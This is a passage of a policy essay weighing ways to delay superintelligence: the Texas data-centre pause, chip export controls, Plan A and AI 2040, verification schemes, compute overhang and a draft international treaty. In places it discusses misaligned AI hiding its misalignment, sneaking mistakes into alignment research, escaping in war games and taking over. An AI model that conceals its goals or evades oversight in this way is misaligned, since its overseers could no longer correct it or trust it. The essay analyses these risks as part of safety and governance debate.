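The order had two large exemptions, as TechSpot explained: places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, and projects that generated their own electricity. Lawyers noticed these quickly, and Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider alternatives that didn't require ERCOT's process. This is leakage within a single state, since a developer can avoid the restriction by installing a gas turbine rather than moving the project to another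 country.

Abbott narrowed that route on 21 September by telling the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. Two campaign groups reported that within days the regulator had issued preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*). Abbott's press secretary replied that the regulator had approved no permits. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, after eight weeks, and the first new permit seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

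The grid pause has lasted longer. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. The audit reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, has promised her own pause after she takes office in January.

Lacalle writes that the Texas pause put almost 20% of planned American capacity at risk of delay. On his figures, if the pause had blocked a fifth of new American computing for four months and no chips had gone elsewhere, the world's stock of AI chips would have ended up about 5% smaller than otherwise, which happens to be almost exactly the cut that Yudkowsky imagined. Making up the loss would have taken about 16 days.

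The true effect was probably much smaller. Many projects would not have opened during those four months anyway, and some will never be built. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it excluded 373 projects, with a total demand of 302 gigawatts, from its first study. The chairman of the utility commission had already said that much of the demand "will not actually come here". Developers often apply in several places for a single data centre, so a pause delays far less capacity than the queue lists.

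### Four years of chip controls on China

The longest real test of a partial cut in computing power began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The original rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia soon designed versions with slower connections that it could legally sell in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 of these chips to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

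The department closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for connection speed. Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20, which calculated more slowly but had plenty of fast memory and was good at running trained models. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider licences for the H200, a much more powerful chip, case by case. One condition limits sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States. The rule still barred Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Chinese government has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that the United States allows.

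China has faced a series of limits on chips, some with obvious loopholes, and they have loosened as well as tightened. They have probably still reduced its supply. Lacalle says about 10% of the computing power installed since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, and he treats access to advanced chips as China's main constraint.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This gap doesn't show how long the chip controls have delayed China, because that depends on how advanced Chinese models would be if China had had all the chips it wanted, which nobody can observe.

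The controls may have caused only part of China's seven-month lag. American companies were already ahead before October 2022, and they had more money and more experience with large models. If China would have been five months behind without the controls, the controls added only two months. Chinese companies also bought chips in advance when they expected new restrictions, so the controls' effect in the early years may be a poor guide to their effect later.

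The effect of the controls could also be larger than the gap, because without them China might have caught up or taken the lead. A follower can learn from the leader's published methods and finished products, which keeps it fairly close even with far fewer chips. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a country with a seventh as much should be roughly 15 to 17 months behind if nothing else differs. A seven-month gap suggests that Chinese developers have found ways to make up for some of the shortage. This comparison is crude, because American computing power is split among several rival companies and much of it serves customers instead of training new models.

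Test scores can also understate the effects of the chip shortage. A Chinese company might match an American model on a test but have too few chips to serve many customers or run many experiments. If AI systems start doing most of the research, a company with few chips can run only a few of them. The gap could then widen quickly, even after staying at seven months for years.

### How developers get round a shortage of chips

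The most reliable way for a developer to get around a chip shortage is to use better algorithms, which reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Customs checks cannot stop algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every m months, a developer with a tenth of the required chips can reach that ability after about 3.3 × m months, because a tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings.

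Estimates of m vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the computing needed for a standard level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the computing needed halves about every six months.

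| Estimate | Computing needed halves every | Time to make up for a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 4.4 years |
| Language models, slow end of range | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| Language models, central estimate | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess for 2025 | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| Language models, fast end of range | 5 months | 1.4 years |

These estimates predate the faster progress of 2026, so the true figure may now be near the bottom of the table or beyond it. They also assume that a developer short of chips can find or copy the new methods. Josephson found that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing to discover, which suggests that such a developer would often have to copy them.

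This is a serious problem for a law that sets a fixed limit, such as the superintelligence bill's 10^25 operations. On the central estimate, a year later a developer could match the ability of a model at that limit with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and stay within the law. A legislature would have to keep lowering the limit, which would restrict more and more ordinary research.

Algorithmic progress is less of a problem for a limit that only aims to keep one country behind another. A better algorithm also helps an American company with ten times as many chips as its Chinese competitor, and the American company can use it to train a stronger model. Algorithmic progress lets China reach *today's* frontier despite the controls, but it doesn't by itself let China catch up, because the frontier will have moved.

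Smuggling and renting narrow the gap by giving the follower computing power that the controls were meant to deny it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the smuggling. Renting is simpler than smuggling, since the controls apply mainly to shipping chips, not to using them from another country. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained their AI on rented Nvidia chips and took the results home. The American data-centre bill has a similar weakness, because it would ban exports of hardware but still allow foreign companies to rent existing American data centres.

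A follower can also use distillation, which means training its model on a leading model's answers to problems rather than working out the solutions itself. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with these companies and favours strict chip controls. But distillation clearly works, and it would help to explain why the gap is shorter than one would expect from the difference in computing power.

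Distillation also makes the follower's speed depend on the leader's. A company that learns from another company's models can get close behind with few resources, but it has nothing to copy once it draws level. Distillation therefore narrows the gap, but the follower remains much less likely than the leader to reach superintelligence first.

### Slowing the country that is behind

Countries race in the same way as companies. Suppose an American company will build superintelligence in 48 months and a Chinese company will build it in 55. If new chip controls push the Chinese company's date back to 61 months, superintelligence still arrives in 48.

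Slowing a follower delays superintelligence only if the follower would otherwise have overtaken the leader. If the Chinese company would have finished in 45 months and the controls delayed it to 51, superintelligence would arrive in 48 months, when the American company finishes, instead of 45. Nobody knows who would win, so the controls probably cause some delay on average, but a country that is seven months behind and learning mostly by imitation isn't the most likely winner.

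The controls matter more for the longer pause they allow the leader to take. In the first example, the American company could pause for up to seven months before the Chinese company overtook it, or up to thirteen with the controls. If it paused for the extra six months, and each year of delay lowered the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, expected deaths would fall by 82 million. If it instead kept its original schedule and used the larger lead to sell more products, expected deaths would not fall.

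A moratorium in the United States, by contrast, slows the leader, so it postpones the arrival of superintelligence, but only until the follower gets there. In the same example, even a complete stop to American AI research would cause a delay of only seven months without chip controls and thirteen with them. The delay might be somewhat longer, because Chinese companies would have fewer American models to learn from. Slowing other countries lets an American slowdown last longer, which is a better reason for the export provision than the one Yudkowsky gives.

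Lacalle's main objection to the moratorium is that each year of delay brings Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers closer while American capacity stands still. He is right that the moratorium would use up part of the American lead. Whether that is bad depends on what the United States would otherwise have done with the lead, and on whether a Chinese developer would be more or less careful than an American one. Chip controls have a similar drawback, because they give China a strong reason to make its own chips. The better China becomes at making them, the less a future American government can slow it down by refusing to sell.

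The lead over China is also hard to use, because if the leading American company slowed down, an American rival only three months behind would overtake it before a Chinese company did. The American companies would have to slow down together to use all thirteen months of the lead.

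## A ten-year coordinated slowdown

A slowdown by American companies alone would last only until a Chinese developer caught up, but a slowdown by both countries could last as long as their agreement held. Several researchers have worked out what ten years might achieve, and they make the most detailed case that a lawful delay can prevent a catastrophe instead of only postponing it.

### Five plans and their risks

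In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, describes five futures that differ in how hard people try to keep control of AI. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
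| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, using its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | none |

He put the probability of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, came out at about 45%, with Plans B and C between A and D. (Some people might survive a takeover, so these are not quite probabilities that everyone dies.)

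Moving from Plan D to Plan A therefore gains about ten years and lowers the risk by 38 percentage points, or 3.8 points a year. That is nearly twice the more generous rate used for the 12-day delay. Greenblatt has since raised the estimated risk under Plan A to about 19%, which brings the average reduction down to 2.6 points a year.

Both figures include the effects of things other than extra time, so neither shows what one more year would do. Moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 points with hardly any extra time, because a few people with some computing power do safety work that would otherwise not happen. Under Plan A, there is far more of this effort, and governments check what companies are doing. The worlds also differ in ways that nobody chose. Governments are more likely to sign a strong agreement if they have seen clear evidence of danger, and in such a world companies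 would probably take more care even without an agreement. An average over ten years also doesn't show whether the first year helps as much as the last.

All these numbers are one researcher's judgments. thezvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in forecasting AI progress in 2025. That is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will soon be able to do, but nobody has a track record of forecasting takeovers. In 2025 Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies and don't require a treaty.

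### Moving superintelligence from 2030 to 2040

In July 2026, Greenblatt and several colleagues published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed story about how Plan A might go. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that when a politician proposes, say, banning data centres, people should ask whether they have an equally good idea of where everything ends up.

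Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan's main aim is to prevent a software intelligence explosion. Companies could still build data centres, sell AI services and improve their models at a moderate pace. His colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the same development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

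In the story, development stops completely only twice, though Semafor described the proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research. The first stop lasts about six months in 2029, while governments set up the monitoring. The second comes later in the 2030s, when AI systems outperform the best human experts and developers reach the limit of what they think they can control. It lasts until researchers solve alignment, even if that takes much longer than planned.

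Ordinary people would hardly notice a slowdown. In the story, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs. The rest live partly on a government dividend. Kokotajlo thinks AI at the level of human experts is useful enough to transform the economy but weak enough to control, so the world can wait at that level.

The slowdown is meant to give researchers time to work on alignment in several stages. Developers would first build systems for controlling AI that might be misaligned, with independently trained AIs monitoring one another and teams of people trying to defeat the safeguards. They would then use better training data and tools for inspecting a model's internals to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every conceivable situation. Huge numbers of those AIs would work on alignment, helping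 researchers try to design a kind of AI that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe.

Kokotajlo thinks ten years probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could plausibly finish it in a few years. The plan therefore depends on finishing the research sooner as well as delaying superintelligence.

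Yudkowsky's guess of thirty years or more is closer to this than it looks, because he and Kokotajlo agree that a decade of human work alone would not be enough. They disagree about whether anyone could trust an AI that was good enough at alignment research to make the difference. If a billion copies of a misaligned AI did the research, they might hide a great many mistakes in it.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI that realizes it is misaligned may conceal the fact until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on noticing each problem and fixing it. He expects them to need several fresh starts with different designs, and a slowdown gives them time for those. With years to spare, a company could throw away a suspicious model and spend six months training another, and it could adopt a safety method that needs ten times as much computing power. A company with a three-month lead can't easily do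 either.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has changed his mind once about how likely this is. Even if governments did adopt the plan, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. If that means everyone dies, expected deaths would be about 1.2 billion.

He considers a loss of control more likely than not on the present course. If the risk is 50% without a deal and 15% with one, raising the chance of a deal by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.35 points. That means about 29 million fewer expected deaths, more than five times the benefit of a 12-day delay at the generous rate. Yudkowsky's advice to concentrate on a worldwide agreement looks sensible on these numbers, provided campaigners can raise the chance of one by that much.

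### Checking that nobody cheats

Each country would declare its data centres, let the other inspect them, and regulate its own companies, so neither government would have to trust the other. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the world's useful AI computing power is in large data centres, which are hard to hide.

Companies would also have to publish what happens in the data centres they use for research, including their models' designs and training methods. Conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to ordinary audits because a company could misbehave between monthly visits, or disguise dangerous training as harmless alignment research without an auditor noticing. Rival companies would have the expertise to spot the dangerous training and a commercial reason to complain. Some of his co-authors thought normal auditing would probably be enough, and he admits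 that full publication may be the part of the plan least likely to happen.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that governments could check limits on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and build another centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing private data. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost several billion dollars, and later monitoring to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

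Governments could start without that equipment. Inspectors could visit every data centre and touch the chips to confirm that they were cold, and so switched off. But their owners would earn nothing from them until monitored data centres were ready. Kokotajlo thinks that would take six to eighteen months in a crash programme.

Smuggled chips are harder to deal with. If the Chinese government doesn't know where they are, it can't prove that it is keeping the agreement, even if it wants to. Badly enforced export controls therefore make a later deal harder, so Kokotajlo would either enforce them properly or repeal them.

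His team also imagined a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station, and calculated how much electricity and how many smuggled chips it could obtain. They concluded that it would be too small to overtake the open projects within a few years, although it could become dangerous over decades. He adds that if a secret project with 1% of the world's computing power could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies would get there within months if nobody slowed them down, so the present race would be more dangerous too.

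This is a good reply to people who oppose the deal because they think the present course is safer, but it is less reassuring about the deal itself, since both could fail. Publication would also give a secret project the open projects' methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the central estimate for language models, a project with a hundredth of the chips needed to match today's frontier would have to wait about 4.4 years to do so. Plan A would lengthen that wait by slowing the search for better algorithms, but ten years is a long time to keep the search slow.

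A commenter on the forum copy of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* similarly objected that if researchers can still exchange ideas freely, one may publish an algorithm so efficient that it produces superintelligence on modest hardware, making controls on data centres useless. The commenter wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, and wanted Chinese and American officials to work in each other's laboratories.

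One reply was that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make the breakthrough alone. Another commenter asked what would happen if the two governments kept such an algorithm to themselves. Each could run it in secret, and the agreement would last only if both feared misalignment enough not to. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside scientists to challenge a company's claim that its system was safe. It would probably slow research more than Plan A does, but it would reduce the scrutiny that Kokotajlo thinks regulators need.

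He worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the first years of the deal, when they have the least experience.

### How spare chips shorten a delay

A slowdown in research doesn't necessarily stop factories from making chips, so an overhang of spare chips can build up while the agreement holds.

Suppose that in 2029 companies are one year away from superintelligence, and governments agree to stop AI research. Chip factories keep running, and the new chips serve customers. In 2033 the agreement collapses, and companies switch the chips to research. They still have to do the work they would have done in 2029, but with far more computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that the work might take one month instead of a year.

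The research equation from the 5% case gives a similar result. If available research effort triples every year, it is 81 times as large after four years. At λ = 0.5, research then goes nine times as fast, and the remaining work takes about seven weeks. Superintelligence still arrives 3.1 years later than without the agreement.

The next table gives the results for other pauses under the same assumptions. Research stops completely during each pause, but the number of people and chips available for research keeps tripling each year.

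| Length of pause | Time remaining when it starts | Delay to superintelligence | Time from the restart to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 years | 23 days | 3.6 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 years | 1 year | 3.1 years | 7 weeks |
| 10 years | 1 year | 9 years | 2 days |

An early, short pause achieves very little. A six-month pause that starts four years before superintelligence is due delays it by 23 days. Companies will have so many more chips later that six months of early research is a small part of the total, and they make up nearly all of the lost time. The same pause causes a delay six times as long if it starts when superintelligence is six months away.

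Overhang can't cancel the whole delay in this model. A company that has paused never has more knowledge or more chips than it would have had without the pause. The slowdown could make superintelligence arrive earlier only if it somehow led people to make extra chips or think of ideas they otherwise wouldn't have had.

After a long pause, the greater danger is how quickly AI would advance once it ends. The two-day figure in the last row is unrealistic, since experiments need time to run and chip production could hardly triple every year for a decade. But even seven weeks would leave little time to test a new system, notice a warning sign and persuade a government to act. A deal that collapses could therefore be more dangerous than no deal, if the months of testing lost at the end would have improved safety more than the three years gained beforehand. That is possible if the most important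 safety research needs the most advanced models.

### If the deal breaks down

Plan A addresses overhang by making the new chips easy to destroy. If the deal collapsed, each country could disable the data centres the other had built since signing. Companies would be left with roughly their 2029 supply of chips, so the last year's worth of research would again take about a year.

Kokotajlo suggests two methods and would use both. The chips could stop working unless the rival country regularly sent them a code. Each country could also build its new data centres in a third country, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China, where the rival could seize them without firing missiles at cities. He is open to other host countries and thinks some would volunteer in return for money or influence.

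The threat to destroy a rival's data centres may not be believable, however. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, pointed out that nuclear deterrence works because a country under attack expects to retaliate. Here, a government that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own data centres, and by then much of its economy would depend on them. If China broke the agreement, the United States might put up with it. The spare chips would then survive, and research would speed up enormously.

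Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He imagines an American president who believes that alignment research has succeeded and lets companies go ahead, while other governments are worried but not worried enough to wreck the world economy. He thinks this would still be better than the present situation, because governments would have had several years to study the evidence, and if they did nothing, the danger probably wouldn't be extreme. But this argument relies on governments judging the danger correctly, which is what he most fears they will get wrong.

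Davidson would limit chips instead of algorithms. Companies could keep looking for better methods, but they couldn't build more data centres. If the agreement broke down, they would have no stock of new chips to switch on, and building up a stock would take years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement favoured something similar, and thought heavy restrictions on chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

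Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version for three reasons. Governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. Extra chips would also make it easier to use safe methods that need more computing power. And he suspects that a new kind of AI is more likely to defeat existing safeguards than a larger number of familiar AIs.

The better choice probably depends on how the agreement is likely to end. Davidson's version leaves the world much safer if the agreement collapses suddenly and nobody destroys the chips, but Kokotajlo's gives safety researchers more computing power and fewer surprises if it holds for the full ten years.

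### The 2023 pause debate

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company agreed to pause.

Probably the strongest argument against the letter was the AI researcher Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, published that September. She thought alignment researchers learn mainly by testing real systems. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments. A long pause could return them to a similar position. She also expected overhang to cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended, which would give researchers less time to adapt to each new model.

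The first half of Belrose's argument is weaker now because researchers can learn much more from the models of 2026, which is why Amodei changed his mind about pausing. But new models will keep raising questions. Plan A partly accommodates her point by letting development continue to the level of human experts before the long stop.

Her argument about overhang depends on how much time remains before superintelligence. If it was more than four years away in 2023, a six-month pause in research would have delayed it by less than 23 days in the model above, unless the pause had also discouraged companies from buying chips. Kokotajlo now thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a pause begun soon would lose much less of its value to overhang than one in 2023, although companies could still rush afterwards.

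### Why five years might be better than ten

Most of the time added by a long slowdown can also be lost. Suppose a ten-year slowdown keeps safety researchers away from advanced models, and this delays their readiness by eight years. The net gain is two years. If a five-year slowdown comes when the models are useful for safety research, and delays readiness by only one year, the net gain is four years.

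Something like the first case has happened in the AI Futures Project's war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. The group has run about 100, and in about ten the players began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. Those games went better on average. But in roughly two, governments only cut computing power and didn't find out what companies did with the rest. They kept cutting, so few people could work with advanced AI, and the AI systems couldn't help much with alignment research. After several years the world was hardly better prepared. A new American administration then removed the limits, companies rushed ahead, and misaligned AIs took over.

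We can't estimate how probable this is from a war game, because the players know they are playing and the organizers choose the rules. But it does show how a slowdown can use up years of political support without making anyone safer. To avoid this, Kokotajlo proposes slowing the dangerous research while letting safety researchers, and the AIs that help them, use plenty of computing power.

Waiting for the ideal moment is risky too. In many of the other games, governments agreed to shut down AI only after a system had escaped, when it was usually too late. In reality, a company might also make a breakthrough before negotiations finished. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. He thinks this is more realistic, and that China would take the request more seriously if American companies had already made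 real sacrifices.

As a first step, he suggests requiring leading companies to use at most 20% of their computing power for research and training and the rest to serve customers. He thinks they now use about half for research. He guesses that the rule would slow AI progress by 25–50%, which is consistent with a 60% cut in research effort at λ = 0.5. But if the companies' total computing power kept tripling every year, they would be using as much for research as before within about ten months, and that amount would keep growing. The rule would be cheap to enforce and would give negotiators some time, but it couldn't replace a ten-year agreement.

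Kokotajlo would also reconsider Plan A if he became convinced that governments could make agreements that last for decades. He says the argument for shutting down AI development altogether would then be much stronger.

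## A worldwide ban with gaps

Kokotajlo would slow AI development and let it continue under supervision. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban will accomplish nothing unless it is "effective everywhere", even in Iceland.

People break every law, so even a worldwide ban would have gaps. A country that openly allows the work is a far more dangerous gap than a few hundred chips in a warehouse, although Yudkowsky's phrase rules out both.

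### The lowest dike

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round, low-lying island called Anarchia, where each family owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its own coast. If nine families build three-metre dikes and the tenth builds a one-metre dike, a two-metre flood comes in over the tenth dike and covers the whole island. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good because the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone, whereas with coal the total matters.

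Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods, such as a shared dike, less than one might fear, because a family that builds its section too low floods its own house too. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its own citizens would have the same reason to obey a ban. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would expect to gain enormously by building it first, so the participants least worried about the danger are the most likely to break the ban.

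Under a ban, superintelligence arrives when the fastest project the ban failed to stop succeeds. In this respect, a ban fits Hirshleifer's model. But in that model the sea comes through a gap straight away, while an AI project needs chips, people and time. If Iceland were the only country where the work was legal, investors would have good reason to send their chips and researchers there, and the delay might be short. If Iceland had also banned the work and someone hid 500 chips in a Reykjavik warehouse, the project could not advertise for staff or order more chips from Nvidia.

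In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how much time a partial pause would gain. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before someone elsewhere did. They wrote the draft to close the remaining gaps, but they also say that a pause of only five years "might reduce risk substantially", which implies that a ban could help even if it eventually failed.

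### What the draft treaty would do

The United States and China would run the agreement together as the first members of its council, and either could veto any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Other countries could join and keep using AI chips under supervision. Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy any.

The draft would ban any AI training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek used about three times that for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could add more than 10^23 operations of training to any of them. To train a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and could use only training methods from an approved list. Smaller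 runs would need no permission.

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and put it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A cluster that size would take about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing AI services on them, while inspectors, cameras and power meters monitored the chips for forbidden training.

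Inspectors would also track new chips after they leave the factory. The small number of suppliers makes this easier. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print them. The council could cap annual production too, so that no country could stockpile chips to race ahead if the agreement ended.

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection. If the council approved it unanimously, the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites to monitor the other, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. This is a serious weakness because China and the United States are the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

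Members would first impose sanctions on a project that continued despite the ban. They could then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. They would have to explain publicly what they had targeted and what would make them stop. Yudkowsky would have diplomats explain these consequences in advance to a country such as North Korea, because he thinks wars often start when a government fails to foresee how others will respond. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

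Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence. But many international lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it. The legal case for enforcement is therefore weakest against countries that haven't signed, which may well be the ones to break the ban.

The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They think this could take decades. They want countries to spend the time on alignment research and on preventing mass unemployment, misuse of AI and extreme concentrations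 of power. Yudkowsky has also suggested in interviews using the time to make humans more intelligent, so that they would have a better chance of solving alignment.

### Why the ban covers research as well as chips

A single 2017 paper introduced the algorithm behind today's language models, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear another like it. If people could train powerful AI on home computers, they write in *Why a research ban?*, governments would need much more onerous measures, which would fail sooner. They therefore want to make it illegal to publish better AI algorithms. The draft treaty would also ban funding or teaching prohibited research, and restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to train one AI across many small clusters. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

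Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After two and a half years at that rate, one H100 chip could do what 16 can do today, and inspectors would have to search for individual chips.

A ban that controls 99% of chips would weaken in the same way. Suppose a hidden project has the other 1%, and with today's algorithms it would need a hundred times as many chips to build superintelligence. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the project will have enough chips in 4.2 years. The table shows how much longer it takes if governments also stop most research on algorithms. It assumes λ = 0.5, so cutting research a hundredfold makes progress ten times slower.

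| Algorithm research stopped | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the hidden 1% of chips is enough | H100s that match 16 of today's, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 4.2 years | 0.0003 |
| 90% | 1.4× | 13 years | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1.12× | 42 years | 5 |
| 99.9% | 1.035× | 130 years | 11 |

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a law against publishing would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. If they are anywhere near right, the research ban would keep the chip limits useful for decades instead of a few years.

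Progress is less steady in practice than in the table. The 2017 algorithm cut the computing needed about sevenfold in one step, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than today's. But researchers in hiding could not share results freely or run the large experiments that many of the best improvements need.

A hidden project would not need many people. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that only hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier AI, and DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 199 authors. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one of 1,000. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, 30 times the treaty's cap. The chips would have cost around $31 million in 2025. A rich sponsor might therefore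 far exceed the cap unnoticed, although nobody knows whether a model of that size could be dangerous.

Existing AI models could also do some of the research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that models weren't obviously good enough at research for this to matter, and their draft lets people keep running them. But by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing many of its research tasks. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control what people run as well as what they train, which would require more invasive inspections. A ban that began in 2027 might need those inspections from the start.

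The plan in *AI 2040* is safe partly because a secret project on smuggled chips falls behind the legal ones. Under a complete ban, a secret project would have no newly published methods to copy, so it would probably take longer to become dangerous, but no legal project would be ahead of it when it did. Scher and colleagues admit that world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

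Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over such long periods. If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting the thirty years that Yudkowsky once guessed alignment might take. At 5% a year, the chance is 21%.

### How well the world stopped nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a worldwide ban can work is that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons far more than many people expected. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four at the time, and more than sixty years later there are nine.

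The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, probably deserves some of the credit, though it's hard to know how much. Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the worst case. Some countries also didn't build nuclear weapons partly because the United States had promised to defend them.

A ban on superintelligence would have to work much better than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974, four years after it took effect. North Korea withdrew and built bombs despite sanctions. The world has survived these failures because one more nuclear power makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely but doesn't cause it. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, the first failure of a ban would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues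 cite the same four countries to explain why their draft goes further than the nuclear treaty, which does not commit its members to stop outsiders.

The nuclear treaty also let five countries keep the weapons they already had, whereas the draft would require the leaders in AI to stop too. AI is worth far more money than bombs, and one commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* doubted that threats of punishment could hold back a technology with such large commercial rewards. Cheating also gets easier over time, because the computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, while a bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did in 1970.

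In other ways AI should be easier to control than nuclear weapons. Many countries can mine uranium, but hardly any can make advanced AI chips. A nuclear weapon may also protect the government that owns it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. That danger deters only people who believe in it, so a ban would depend heavily on persuading governments that it is real.

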